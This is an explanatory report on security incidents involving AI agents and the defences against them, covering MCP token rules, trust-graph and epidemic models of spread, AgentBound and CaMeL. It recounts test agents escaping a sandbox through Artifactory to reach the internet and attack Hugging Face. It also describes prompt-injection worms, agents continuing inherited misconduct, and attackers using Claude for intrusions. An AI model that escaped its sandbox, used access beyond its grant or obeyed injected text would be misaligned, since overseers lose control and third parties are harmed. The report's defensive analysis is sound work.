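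Press accounts have given AI a larger role than this evidence supports. Constantin (2026) opens *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* by describing attackers who used the AI tool to take control of the wallets, but later reports that they used it to reach two developers' systems, nine days before they reached the signing service.

Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026), published by Futurism, went further by blaming vibe coding, which means writing software by describing it to an AI model. One engineer had been looking for an AI coding tool, but a fake copy of an ordinary installer infected his computer, and Binance replaced that computer. The October stage started from the other engineer's computer, which had been compromised through the job interview.

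Labels other than AI can also draw attention away from a cause. Binance called the malware "0-day", a term for flaws that defenders don't yet know about. Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst, objected that two employees had been talked into running malware, and that the term isn't a way to disclaim fault.

Nearly all of the path would still have existed without AI, and the step on 20 October might have too. Nothing published suggests that AI made the attack faster. The attackers spent months on deception, and after reaching the engineers' computers they waited nine more days.

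The theft was very fast, but that speed required only a script. According to Mynavi News, the thieves moved about 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five wallets in four minutes. They had also given themselves authority over another wallet, and stopping withdrawals did not cancel that authority. Binance removed it about four hours after the XRP transfers began. Ordinary automation, like AI agents, can act too fast for human defenders to stop.

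### Cathedral and Anthropic

In early October 2026, the security startup Cathedral told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems while taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. According to Inc. Russia's account of a Washington Post report, Cathedral's researchers exploited flaws in software that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration. They found routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages in which staff discussed Anthropic's most advanced models.

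Cathedral presented this as a warning to every company, because weaknesses in ordinary business software had exposed one of the most technically advanced companies. A senior Trump administration official, speaking anonymously, said that if a newly founded startup could do it, Chinese organisations probably wouldn't have much trouble.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as access to a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems. These systems held contact details for some customers and partners, and basic account records. The researchers did not reach customers' messages, the models' replies, source code or model weights. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off the access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

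The company also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

Cathedral and Anthropic both had reasons to describe the breach as they did. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and had recently won contracts with three federal agencies, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI startup Cognition, studied Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought they exposed a gap in how Anthropic dealt with its software suppliers, but he also called connecting outside applications an acute problem for the whole industry. His view seems the most reasonable. The intruders missed the most valuable assets, but staff messages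 can reveal a company's plans and sometimes contain passwords.

The attack path didn't depend on AI, since the flaws were in other companies' products and a human could have found them. The agents' speed seems to be better evidence that they matter. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes human researchers who tried for several days and failed, and agents that then found a way in within 12 hours.

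But this wasn't a fair comparison, because by Anthropic's account the researchers spent those first days attacking Anthropic's own software directly and only then turned to outside suppliers' tools. The agents may have succeeded because they were better at the work or because they had an easier target. Playtech's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart* adds that the published details don't show how much of the intrusion the agents carried out on their own.

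### The intrusion that Sysdig recorded

The most detailed evidence on speed comes from the cloud-security company Sysdig. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion on 10 May 2026 that began on a server running marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser. The server was open to the internet and had a known flaw. The intruder copied two cloud credentials from it and used them to fetch a login key from a store of secrets. That key gave access to a gateway server, from which the intruder copied an internal database.

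Clark gives the duration as under an hour, but the times in the report add up to about 69 minutes:

| Stage | Duration |
|---|---|
| Entering the marimo server and collecting credentials | About 15 minutes |
| Pause before the first use of those credentials | 48 minutes |
| Getting the login key from the cloud account | About 4 minutes |
| Exploring the gateway server and copying the database | Just under 2 minutes |

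Most of the elapsed time was therefore a pause. Once the intruder began using the cloud credentials, the rest of the attack took less than six minutes, so a security team that needed ten minutes to read an alert would have been too late to save the database.

Clark never saw the model, but infers from the recorded commands that an agent was choosing them as it went. The intruder formatted the output so that another program could read it, and took passwords and other values from one result to use in the next step. A planning note in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", had ended up among the commands. The intruder ran eight sessions from six addresses in under two minutes, and a person probably couldn't have written such a note while doing that.

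Clark's argument about the choice of database tables is weaker than the others. Clark treats the choice as a guess based on a model's general knowledge, because nothing on the gateway server identified the application that owned the database. But the intruder had requested a list of the tables eight seconds before copying the first one, so the name may have come from that list. An agent could have read the list and chosen a table in that time, but so could a script that searched for promising names. Taken together, the signs still make an agent the most likely explanation.

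An attacker could have taken the same path without an AI agent. A fix for the flaw was already available, and Sysdig had seen earlier attackers use the flaw to reach cloud credentials in the same way. A script written for this network might have been just as fast. The agent saved the attacker the work of learning the network and writing that script. Clark describes the change as one "of cost, not capability" and expects intrusions of this complexity to become more common as that cost falls.

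Sysdig sells software that detects such intrusions, so it benefits from that forecast. Clark also doesn't say whose systems these were or whether they were decoys. If Sysdig built them to attract attackers, the path through them may have been easier than in a real company's systems.

### How much faster are agents?

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one hacker had used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations, according to Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025). The tool helped the hacker gather information, break into networks, choose which data to take and write the threats.

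In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to target roughly 30 companies and government agencies in an espionage campaign. CBS News' *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its Claude AI chatbot in cyberattacks* quotes the company as saying that the AI made thousands of requests per second, a rate no human team could match.

Only a small number of these attacks worked, despite the high rate of requests. Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* reports Anthropic's estimate that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. But the AI also made up results, so the attackers had to check its output.

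The work that people still do limits how much time an attacker can save. Suppose the AI's 80–90% of the work would have taken a human team 80–90% of its time. Even if the AI had done its share instantly, the campaign would have been at most 5 to 10 times as fast, because people still did the other 10–20% at their own pace. Checking for results the AI had invented would have reduced the gain. These figures describe a 2025 model, and newer ones may need less checking. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked without human direction.

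### What would settle the disagreement?

Companies probably already have some of the missing facts in their records. Binance, for example, could publish what its AI tool did on 20 October. A useful test would be to replace the model with an ordinary program that had the same permissions. If the attackers could still have taken over the two computers, the cause was excessive permissions. If they needed a model to interpret their request or choose an action that nobody had planned, Segal has found something new.

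To measure speed, researchers could give skilled teams with and without agents copies of the same company networks. They could compare how many networks each team entered, how long it took to cross the first boundary and how much each success cost. Both teams would need permission to attack the same suppliers' software, to avoid the problem with the Cathedral comparison.

A trial wouldn't show what criminals do with the same tools, so records of real intrusions would matter too. If Clark is right about cost, multi-step attacks should spread to small organisations that were previously not worth a skilled person's time. If the number of attacks and the kinds of victims stay the same, agents are mostly making the work easier for people who would have got in anyway.

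Faster attacks alone wouldn't prove that agents combine permissions in new ways or that hostile text is a new danger. None of these three cases is known to involve an agent that followed instructions in such text. The evidence that agents can do this comes from demonstrations such as EchoLeak.

The best test may be what happens to companies that restrict their suppliers' access and retire old credentials. If the failures are only the familiar ones, these companies should suffer few cascading compromises, even as attackers adopt agents. But if agents change the problem, intruders will get into some of these companies through permissions that a competent reviewer had checked and approved.

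## How can the reach of a compromise be estimated?

A company that can't restrict every supplier's access at once needs to know which compromise would spread furthest. A map of the trust relationships between systems shows what an intruder could reach. Estimating how much of that an intruder would reach also requires probabilities, which are much harder to find.

### The trust graph

In a trust graph, each component, such as a mailbox, an agent, a token store or a cloud account, is a point. An arrow runs from component u to component v if control of u can give control of v. There may be no arrow back from v to u. For example, whoever controls an integration service's token store can get into a customer's GitHub account, but controlling that account doesn't give access to the token store.

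On this graph, a component's blast radius is every point reachable from it by following arrows. You can find these points by starting with the component and adding everything its arrows lead to, then everything those points lead to, and so on until a round adds nothing new.

The path at Cline, the coding tool with an issue-sorting agent, probably looked like this:

public issue → sorting agent → shared cache → release job → publishing token → users' computers

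Separate reviews of the agent and the release job would have missed this path, because each would have covered only one or two of the arrows. The full path shows that an attack starting in a public issue could reach the computers of everyone who updates Cline. Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* makes the same point about ordinary networks, where lists of assets leave out the security relationships between them.

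The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of components. Only two of the MCP servers in *Parasites in the Toolchain* had all three abilities of the lethal trifecta, but connecting an agent to one server with each ability gives it all three, and there are about 1.6 million ways to do that (121 × 149 × 89). *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) examined the code of open-source servers and likewise found that the risk came less from isolated flaws than from combinations of them, such as weak access control in front of a flawed tool.

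Some steps require two things at once. To read Hugging Face's source code, for example, OpenAI's agents needed both access to the private network and a repository credential. A plain arrow can't show this, but an attack graph can, because it lists the conditions for each step. *ATAG* (2025) builds such graphs for applications made up of several agents, links each step to the next one it makes possible, and gives every complete path a risk score.

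In some systems the blast radius has a provable limit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that if each agent that delegates work passes on no more permission than it has, no agent can reach more than the one above it in the chain. But the proof covers only permissions passed down the chain, so it doesn't limit what an agent can reach with someone else's key that it finds in a file.

No company can map the whole graph of access that an attacker could use. Vercel could have listed the access its employee had granted to Context.ai, but it couldn't have seen the passwords saved on a Context.ai employee's computer.

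### Adding probabilities

A large company's blast radius may include almost everything it owns, in which case knowing the blast radius doesn't help the company decide what to fix first. *The Trust Cascade* (2026), a report from the threat-intelligence company CYFIRMA, traces four incidents through a graph of identities, credentials and grants, but gives no probabilities for the links between them.

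The next step is to give each arrow a probability that an intruder uses it before someone revokes the access. Suppose a path has three arrows with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%. If they are independent, the chance that an intruder gets to the end is:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

If one path to a component has a 1% chance of working and a separate path has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one works is about 6%. Closing the 5% path reduces this to 1%, while closing the 1% path reduces it only to 5%. Adding up the chance of compromise for every component on the graph gives the expected number of compromised components.

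These probabilities depend on what counts as use. For example, revoking the stolen AI keys tracked by Wiz within a day of their theft would have prevented most of the charges, though the thieves would already have tested the keys.

### How many organisations in total?

The total number of victims can be estimated by treating each organisation as a single point. Let N be the number of organisations that an intruder reaches directly from the compromised service. Let R be the mean number of further organisations that the intruder reaches from each of those, and from each later victim.

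The second step then adds N × R organisations on average, the third adds N × R², and so on:

T = N + NR + NR² + NR³ + …

Multiplying both sides by R gives the same series without its first term, so T − RT = N. If R is below 1, the expected total is therefore:

T = N / (1 − R)

Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for diseases that spread weakly between people. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) gives the mean size of an outbreak from a single case as 1/(1 − R).

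Suppose an integration service holds tokens for 1,000 organisations, and a thief copies them all but can use only 2%, so N is 20. If R is 0.5, the expected total is 20 / (1 − 0.5) = 40. If shorter token lifetimes halve both N and R, the expected total falls to 10 / (1 − 0.25), or about 13.

| Scenario (all invented) | N | R | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original service | 20 | 0.5 | 40 |
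| Only N halves | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Only R halves | 20 | 0.25 | About 27 |
| Both halve | 10 | 0.25 | About 13 |
| R is higher than anyone thought | 20 | 0.9 | 200 |

As the last row shows, the expected total is more sensitive to R when R is close to 1. An error of 0.05 barely changes the total when R is 0.25, but a rise from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it to 400.

When R is 1 or more, the series has no finite sum, and the compromise can keep growing until it runs out of organisations or someone stops it. It may still die out by chance early on. In Arinaminpathy and McLean's model, an outbreak with an R of 2 has a 50% chance of dying out if it starts from one case, but only about a one-in-a-million chance if it starts from 20.

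### Where the formula breaks down

The formula gives an average, and very different outcomes can have the same average. In the invented example, each of the 1,000 tokens has a 2% chance of being usable, so the average is 20. If the chances are independent, the thief nearly always finds between about 12 and 28 tokens that work. If instead all 1,000 organisations run the same software, and the thief has a 2% chance of finding a flaw that opens every one of them, the average is still 20. However, the thief then has a 98% chance of getting nothing and a 2% chance of getting all 1,000.

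AI agents often share software. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) found that 12 of the 15 academic trading-agent designs it studied used models from one family. An attack tuned for that family would therefore have about the same chance of success at almost every step of a cascade.

A few services also have far more connections than the rest. Suppose 499 of every 500 organisations give access to no others, and one gives access to 250. R is again 0.5, and the expected total for 20 first victims is again 40. But there is a 96% chance that none of the 20 is well connected, and then the breach stops at 20. Otherwise it reaches at least 270.

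One well-connected victim may also lead to another, as when the compromise of the Trivy scanner led to the compromise of LiteLLM. *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* (2025) shows that an outbreak can persist even with a mean R below 1 if people who spread a disease widely tend to infect others who do the same. The formula would wrongly predict that such an outbreak dies out.

A single R can also mislead when there are different kinds of victim. For example, suppliers might rarely give access to other suppliers, and customers rarely to other customers, while each often gives access to the other. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a synthetic example in which R is below 1 within each of two groups but 1.092 overall, because compromise also spreads between them. Isolating the agents and limiting what they can store reduces the overall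 R to 0.381. These figures illustrate the mathematics and aren't measurements.

Finally, unlike viruses, attackers choose their targets. Railway's attacker favoured customers with many stored variables, so the first victims were not a random sample. An attacker may also stop before reaching everything they could. The agents at Hugging Face accessed customer content in only five datasets, although their blast radius was probably much larger.

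### Published models of agent networks

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closest to measuring R. It simulated people who each had a private AI assistant. The assistants couldn't contact each other, but their users exchanged documents. A hostile instruction in one document could enter an assistant's memory, and the assistant could then pass it on in the next document it wrote.

In the largest simulations, which started with 30 assistants and three hostile documents, assistants infected early each passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average, R, fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. The attack reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of the infections.

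The researchers made spread easier in several ways. They tuned the attack separately for each model, which took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. Every assistant in a simulation ran the same model, and each could send files to the attacker's server, which added a fresh copy of the instruction to those files. The workflows were also synthetic, so 1.3 to 2.1 isn't a reliable estimate of R between real companies.

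In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used measured and assumed numbers to estimate how far a worm could spread among AI assistants. In 2,250 laboratory trials against OpenClaw assistants, the worm succeeded 40% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. They then projected its spread through 40,000 assistants, assuming that in each cycle every assistant contacted five others and owners cleaned 5% of those infected. In this projection, 95–97% of assistants ended up infected.

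The assumed number of contacts, five, matters as much as the measured success rates, because the model multiplies the two. When Zhang and colleagues assumed that owners cleaned half of the infected assistants each cycle, 37–58% stayed infected with five contacts per assistant, but the worm died out with one. They had no data on how many contacts a real OpenClaw assistant has. Their model also gives every assistant the same number, so it leaves out the few highly connected ones that dominated the document simulations.

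*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* uses a simpler rule, in which one compromised agent can start an outbreak if the number of agents it reaches, multiplied by the chance of compromising each, is more than 1. On a forum that every agent reads, even a weak attack can pass this threshold. If one of 101 agents is compromised and has a 2% chance of compromising each of the others, the product is 100 × 0.02 = 2. The success rates used in the study come from published tests of prompt injection, not from forums in use.

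Harmful behaviour may spread between agents without a hostile outsider. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would continue another agent's misconduct. Across 20 scenarios, the agents took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% when they inherited a task that was already going wrong. A group of agents could therefore spread harmful behaviour easily even if it rarely starts any. Wu and colleagues supplied the histories of misconduct themselves, and say that they have not demonstrated a cascade.

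Other work calculates only the blast radius. *MemSentry* (2026) does this for an imaginary company with 20 assets and 28 arrows, in which the most dangerous asset leads to 11 others. A program drew the arrows at random without allowing loops. Real trust graphs have loops, such as the one a package worm follows between packages and their maintainers.

None of these models uses a map of the tokens and permissions that connect real organisations.

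### Why lists of incidents can't give a rate

Wiz's list of AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026 grew to 15. Calculating an incident rate also requires the total number of comparable platforms, which the list doesn't provide. If there were 150, the rate for that month would be 10%, but if there were 1,500, it would be only 1%.

The denominator can also change quickly. In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 464 live MCP servers in one scan and 296 in the next, within about 72 hours. Some of the drop may come from the search rather than from servers shutting down, but either way a rate based on one scan could be wrong by more than a third a few days later.

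CYFIRMA considers the true base rate unknown and calls this "the denominator problem". The nearest substitute it found is a survey in which 88% of organisations reported confirmed or suspected security incidents involving AI agents. The survey had a commercial sponsor and no standard definition of "suspected", so a blocked email could count the same as a stolen database.

The number of organisations affected by the Salesloft Drift thefts is uncertain. CYFIRMA treats 700 as the minimum, although Google gave that figure for organisations potentially affected. CYFIRMA also reports that at least 31 organisations have individually disclosed some impact. The two counts differ by a factor of more than 20, and neither shows how many further organisations the thieves reached through the first ones.

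Nobody can calculate R from the total number of victims without knowing how many were direct victims. A total of 40 could mean 40 direct victims and no further spread, 20 direct victims with an R of 0.5, or four with an R of 0.9. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) shows how epidemiologists deal with this. It uses records of monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo that separated people infected by animals from those infected by other people, and estimates an R of 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.42.

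In the paper's simulations, such estimates of R were fairly reliable if researchers knew of at least 80% of cases. If they found most cases in large outbreaks but missed many small outbreaks entirely, the estimate was too high. Lists of breaches probably have this bias, because a stolen token that led nowhere rarely makes the news. They may also have the opposite bias, because a company that investigates its own breach can't see inside its customers' systems and misses further spread.

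Researchers once had better data on ordinary computer viruses. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) counted incidents in a large, stable group of PCs whose size was known. Only a small fraction of known viruses had caused real incidents, partly because many didn't spread well enough to sustain an epidemic. Estimating the danger from a list of known viruses would therefore have greatly overstated it.

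After each breach, integration services could publish similar data: how many connections they held, how many the thief took, how many of those worked and how many led to another organisation. Composio has published the share of connections stolen, about 0.3%, but not what the thief did with them.

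## Which defences stop a compromise from crossing a boundary?

Nobody has measured how often one compromise leads to another, so nobody can calculate how much a particular defence would reduce the spread. But a company can work out what would have stopped a past compromise from crossing a boundary. The answer depends mostly on whether a credential, code, an instruction or network traffic crossed it.

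### Making a stolen credential less useful

Giving a token few permissions limits what an attacker can do after stealing it. A common mistake is to have a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server list every scope it has, so that agent software requests them all at the start. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with a minimal set and adding scopes when a task needs them.

Suppose the engineer's agent starts with permission only to read tickets. When it tries to file one, the tracker's MCP server rejects the request and returns the name of the missing scope. The agent software sends her back to the consent page, she approves the added scope, and the software retries with a new token. A thief who had copied the first token could have read tickets but not written any.

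This works less well for long jobs, because the agent's token tends to gain permissions over time. The agent software is supposed to request its old scopes together with each new one, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still needs. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the software requests every scope the server lists. A careless list can therefore produce an overly broad token even when the agent's developer has followed the rules.

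Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a token. Keys that expired daily would have been almost worthless to the buyers of the AI keys that Wiz followed. But a short-lived access token offers little protection if the thief can also renew it, as the intruder at Klue could.

MCP requires sign-in servers to regularly replace the refresh tokens of programs that can't store secrets securely, such as laptop applications. A stolen copy then stops working once the genuine program has renewed its token. The requirement doesn't cover services that run on their own servers, which is where Klue and Drift kept their customers' tokens.

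### What the MCP rules require

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. Zhou and colleagues report that MCP added OAuth in March 2025 and that the June 2025 version added a check on which server each token is for.

The Model Context Protocol's current rules, *Authorization* (2026), require agent software that requests a token to name the MCP server it will use the token with. The sign-in server can then mark the token for that MCP server, which must reject any token meant for another service. This protection depends on the sign-in server supporting such marks.

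The rules also ban token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token meant for the final service, such as Google, and forwards it there. The Model Context Protocol guidance gives several reasons:

- A client that holds a token for the final service can go around the MCP server's usage limits and monitoring.
- The final service's logs may attribute a request to the wrong program, which makes an intrusion harder to investigate.
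- If several services accept the same token, an intruder who compromises one of them can use the token at the others.

A drawback of the ban is that the MCP server has to store its own token for the final service. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found that 81 connected to other services in this way. Each of those 81 is a smaller version of the key stores that thieves attacked at Composio and Klue.

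Checking that a token was issued for the service receiving it doesn't restrict who may present it. MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. The thieves in the Salesloft Drift case used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce, so this check would have passed every request. Binding each token to its holder would have been more useful. The holder's program then uses a private key to prove, with each request, that the token is its own, so a thief needs both the key and the token.

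Another rule addresses the confused deputy problem. Some MCP servers use a single identity at an outside service for all their clients. Once the engineer has approved that identity, the service may skip its consent page next time, even if an attacker's program started the request. The MCP server must therefore show its own consent page for each new client, naming the client and listing the permissions it requests.

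The July 2026 revision of MCP made six changes to authorisation. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes them as clarifications of established OAuth practice rather than new ideas. For example, agent software must now check which sign-in server sent a response, if the response identifies one, and must not reuse one server's credentials at another.

The current rules also discourage dynamic client registration, which lets any program register itself with a sign-in server automatically. Zhou and colleagues found flaws related to this feature in 96.6% of the servers they tested. In the preferred replacement, a program identifies itself through a document at a web address its maker controls. But the old method remains available for compatibility, so the flaws won't disappear soon.

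These rules apply only to servers that support authorisation, which is optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's computer are supposed to take their credentials from its environment instead, and environment variables are among the first places that credential-stealing malware looks. A server that requires a token can still be open in practice. In security reports that Padilla filed, fixed tokens were often predictable or even empty.

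### Keeping the token away from the agent

An integration service can make calls on an agent's behalf without giving the agent the access token, so hostile text can't make the agent reveal it. When the agent requests the engineer's latest mail, the service adds her token to the request and returns only the mail.

The service still has to choose the right token. Composio's *Two questions every security review asks us* describes a design in which the customer's application sets the user's identity at the start of a session, and that identity determines which credential the service uses. Nothing the model writes can switch the session to another user. Each tool call also runs in a new container that is deleted afterwards, so hostile code is less likely to persist until the next customer's call. An injected instruction can still cause the agent to misuse the current user's mailbox.

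After its breach in May 2026, Composio announced several other changes:

- Customers will be able to hold the encryption keys for their own stored credentials.
- Composio will show an API key only once, when the customer creates it.
- Its interface now hides users' access tokens, even from customers who had chosen to see them.
- Customers can restrict an API key to approved network addresses.

Customer-held encryption keys would protect a stolen copy of the database. But the service still has to decrypt a token whenever an agent uses it, and Composio's attacker could run code where the tools ran. Such an intruder might still capture tokens as agents use them, though probably far fewer than the database holds.

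The address restriction would stop a thief from using a copied API key on another computer, but it wouldn't protect the GitHub tokens, which work directly at GitHub. Composio limited existing keys to addresses that each customer had used in the two weeks before the incident. This causes trouble for customers whose addresses change, so Composio advised customers without fixed addresses to create unrestricted keys, which the change doesn't protect.

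### Controlling which code runs

A company that pins a version tells its build system to fetch one exact release of a package. LiteLLM's build system fetched the Trivy scanner without pinning it, so it picked up the tampered release. Pinning to a version label isn't enough, because an attacker can move the label to malicious code, as Trivy's attacker did with 76 labels. It is safer to pin to a code calculated from the file's contents, because that code changes if anyone alters the file. However, the company also keeps any flaws in the pinned version until someone updates it.

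Delayed updates are easier to maintain. The build system rejects any release less than, say, three days old, which gives people time to discover a malicious one. The tampered LiteLLM versions were available for about 40 minutes and the tampered Cline release for about eight hours, so even a one-day delay would have avoided both.

OpenAI adopted such a delay after the Axios incident, but not in time to protect every computer from the TanStack attack. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (OpenAI, 2026) reports no evidence of stolen user data or altered software, but the company replaced its Mac signing certificates and asked users to update by 8 May. It had to replace certificates again after the TanStack attack. OpenAI had also been strengthening credential protection in its build system.

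Security companies could still find malware if everyone else waited three days to install new packages, because they open new packages almost immediately. When one of Anthropic's test agents published a malicious package, 15 systems, probably all run by security vendors, installed it within about an hour. A more serious problem is that the delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so companies need a quick way to make exceptions.

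Verifying the publisher helps against impostors, such as the fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face, but it fails when an attacker takes over the real publisher's release process, as happened at Red Hat and TanStack.

Signatures could also reveal when a tool changes after a user has approved it. Acharya and Gupta describe ETDI, a proposal that attaches a cryptographic identity to each tool definition so that the agent software could ask for approval again when the definition changes. Users might see many such requests. Kraishan found that about 40% of registered servers with several versions had changed their description or destination. People who are often asked to approve harmless edits may approve a dangerous one too.

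Isolation means running code in an environment that has only the credentials and network access the code needs. This defence doesn't depend on anyone recognising malicious code. Hugging Face's workers and the security vendor's package scanner both had more access than they needed. The Model Context Protocol guidance recommends a sandbox with minimal default privileges for MCP servers that run on a user's computer. It also requires agent software that offers one-click installation to show the user the full command before running it.

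### Confining an MCP server with AgentBound

Most local MCP servers run with the same access as the person who starts them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permission system like Android's. Each server has a manifest that lists the files, network connections and secrets the server needs. A separate program runs the server and blocks access to anything else, without changes to the server's code.

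One of their examples is a server that appears to look up places on Google Maps but secretly sends its requests to an attacker's address. A manifest that permits only Google's address would block the connection. A manifest would also help against the time-zone converter described earlier, which tricks a model into passing it the contents of a settings file, if the converter ran locally. Converting times doesn't require a network connection, so the manifest wouldn't permit one, and the converter could receive the file but couldn't send it anywhere. The manifest wouldn't protect the file from a remote converter, because the data would already be on its owner's computer.

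Bühler and colleagues collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and generated permission manifests from their source code. They sent 96 manifests to the servers' developers for review. Those who replied agreed that the permission categories covered everything their servers needed, and 80.9% of the manifests were correct without changes. Someone would have to fix the rest, because a manifest that is too narrow breaks the tool and one that is too broad allows access the server doesn't need.

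AgentBound also blocked most of the threats in several deliberately malicious servers, and it added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds, which is too short for a user to notice. The main burden is therefore writing and checking the manifests. The tests did not cover attacks that only change the model's reasoning or output. A malicious server can also misuse the permissions it legitimately has. For example, a mail server that is allowed to send email can send a private message to the wrong person, and no manifest of files and network addresses will prevent it.

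### Separating commands from data with CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is meant to stop hostile text from controlling an agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL combines Willison's earlier two-model design with a record of where each piece of data came from.

Suppose the engineer asks her agent to read a customer's email, find the related code and file a ticket:

1. A planning model reads only her request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the error message, searches the code and files the ticket.
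2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. A second model reads the email and extracts the error message. It has no tools and can't send instructions to the planning model.
4. The interpreter labels the extracted text with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies and allows or refuses the call.

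An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the email. The instruction can still change a value, such as the name of the file to search for. If the search returns a file labelled as readable only by employees, the policy blocks its contents from being added to a ticket that the customer can see.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL and several other defences. None of the older attacks succeeded against any system, even one without a defence, because the underlying model was recent enough to resist them. On new cases generated for the study, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL. But an agent using CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, which filters out injected text, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and kept task completion at 90%. Two other defences, MELON and SecAlign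 70B, did no better than no defence.

These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases. With 40 cases, CaMeL would have let one attack through and PromptArmor three, a difference that could easily be chance. CaMeL would also have completed 11 tasks to PromptArmor's 36, which is much less likely to be chance. A company might reasonably choose PromptArmor's filter on these results, but they don't show what happens when an attacker keeps adjusting the text, which the A2M experiments showed can matter a lot. A filter has to recognise each new wording, while CaMeL's policies apply regardless of wording.

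*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found the same trade-off when it reran CaMeL. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but became far less useful, and with them off, some injections succeeded. In two trials, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the agent wrote a program that carried out whatever the file contained, including the attacker's instructions.

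The policies may not help if the user wants the agent to follow a document. If the engineer tells her agent to pay an invoice as written, the payment details have to come from the invoice, even if a criminal wrote it. CaMeL's original evaluation excluded a case like this as out of scope. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independent systems ran into the same kind of case, and treats it as a limit of the whole approach. It also reports that another design, RANDORI, achieved nearly perfect security without losing usefulness. If other teams can reproduce that result, the loss of usefulness comes from CaMeL's design and not from the approach in general.

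Part of the loss may come from poor documentation. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any results, so it needs to know the format of each tool's reply. Ordinary tool descriptions often leave this out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that adding the missing descriptions was necessary for reasonable performance. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job, though a company whose suppliers often change their tools would have to repeat it.

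OpenAI's coding product uses a lighter method, in which a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks a risky call or asks the user. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs that OpenAI checked. The company also found that its production software and standing instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during the same benchmark. About 700 agents joined the July attack, so a hundredfold cut would still leave about seven, and a single agent was enough to post stolen credentials for the others.

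### Closing the indirect routes out of a network

Before the July 2026 incident, OpenAI ran its test agents in containers without direct internet access. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, an internal service that fetched packages from public registries. The containers' connection to Artifactory and Artifactory's connection to the internet each had a good reason to exist, but together they formed a path to the internet that OpenAI had meant to block.

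On 9 July, an agent gained control of the machine beneath its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection as intended, but the agent then exploited Artifactory and reached the internet through it. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's list of approved web addresses in a similar way.

Repairing the known route kept agents off the internet only briefly. OpenAI found agents misusing Artifactory on 5 July, and over the next day it rebuilt the service, removed a shared credential and blocked the vulnerable functions. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

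OpenAI has since announced a broader redesign. It is limiting outbound traffic to approved destinations and blocking high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service. Risky code must run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is harder to escape from than a container. Separate controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster each restrict traffic, and a compromised workload shouldn't be able to change them. OpenAI also plans to have its own models regularly attack the environment to look for new gaps.

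OpenAI explains what these changes are meant to achieve but gives no test results for them. As an exception, high-risk workloads may still use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages when a task requires it. In May, agents used an earlier service of this kind to create a repository on Hugging Face, so the new one will need strict limits on what it fetches and sends.

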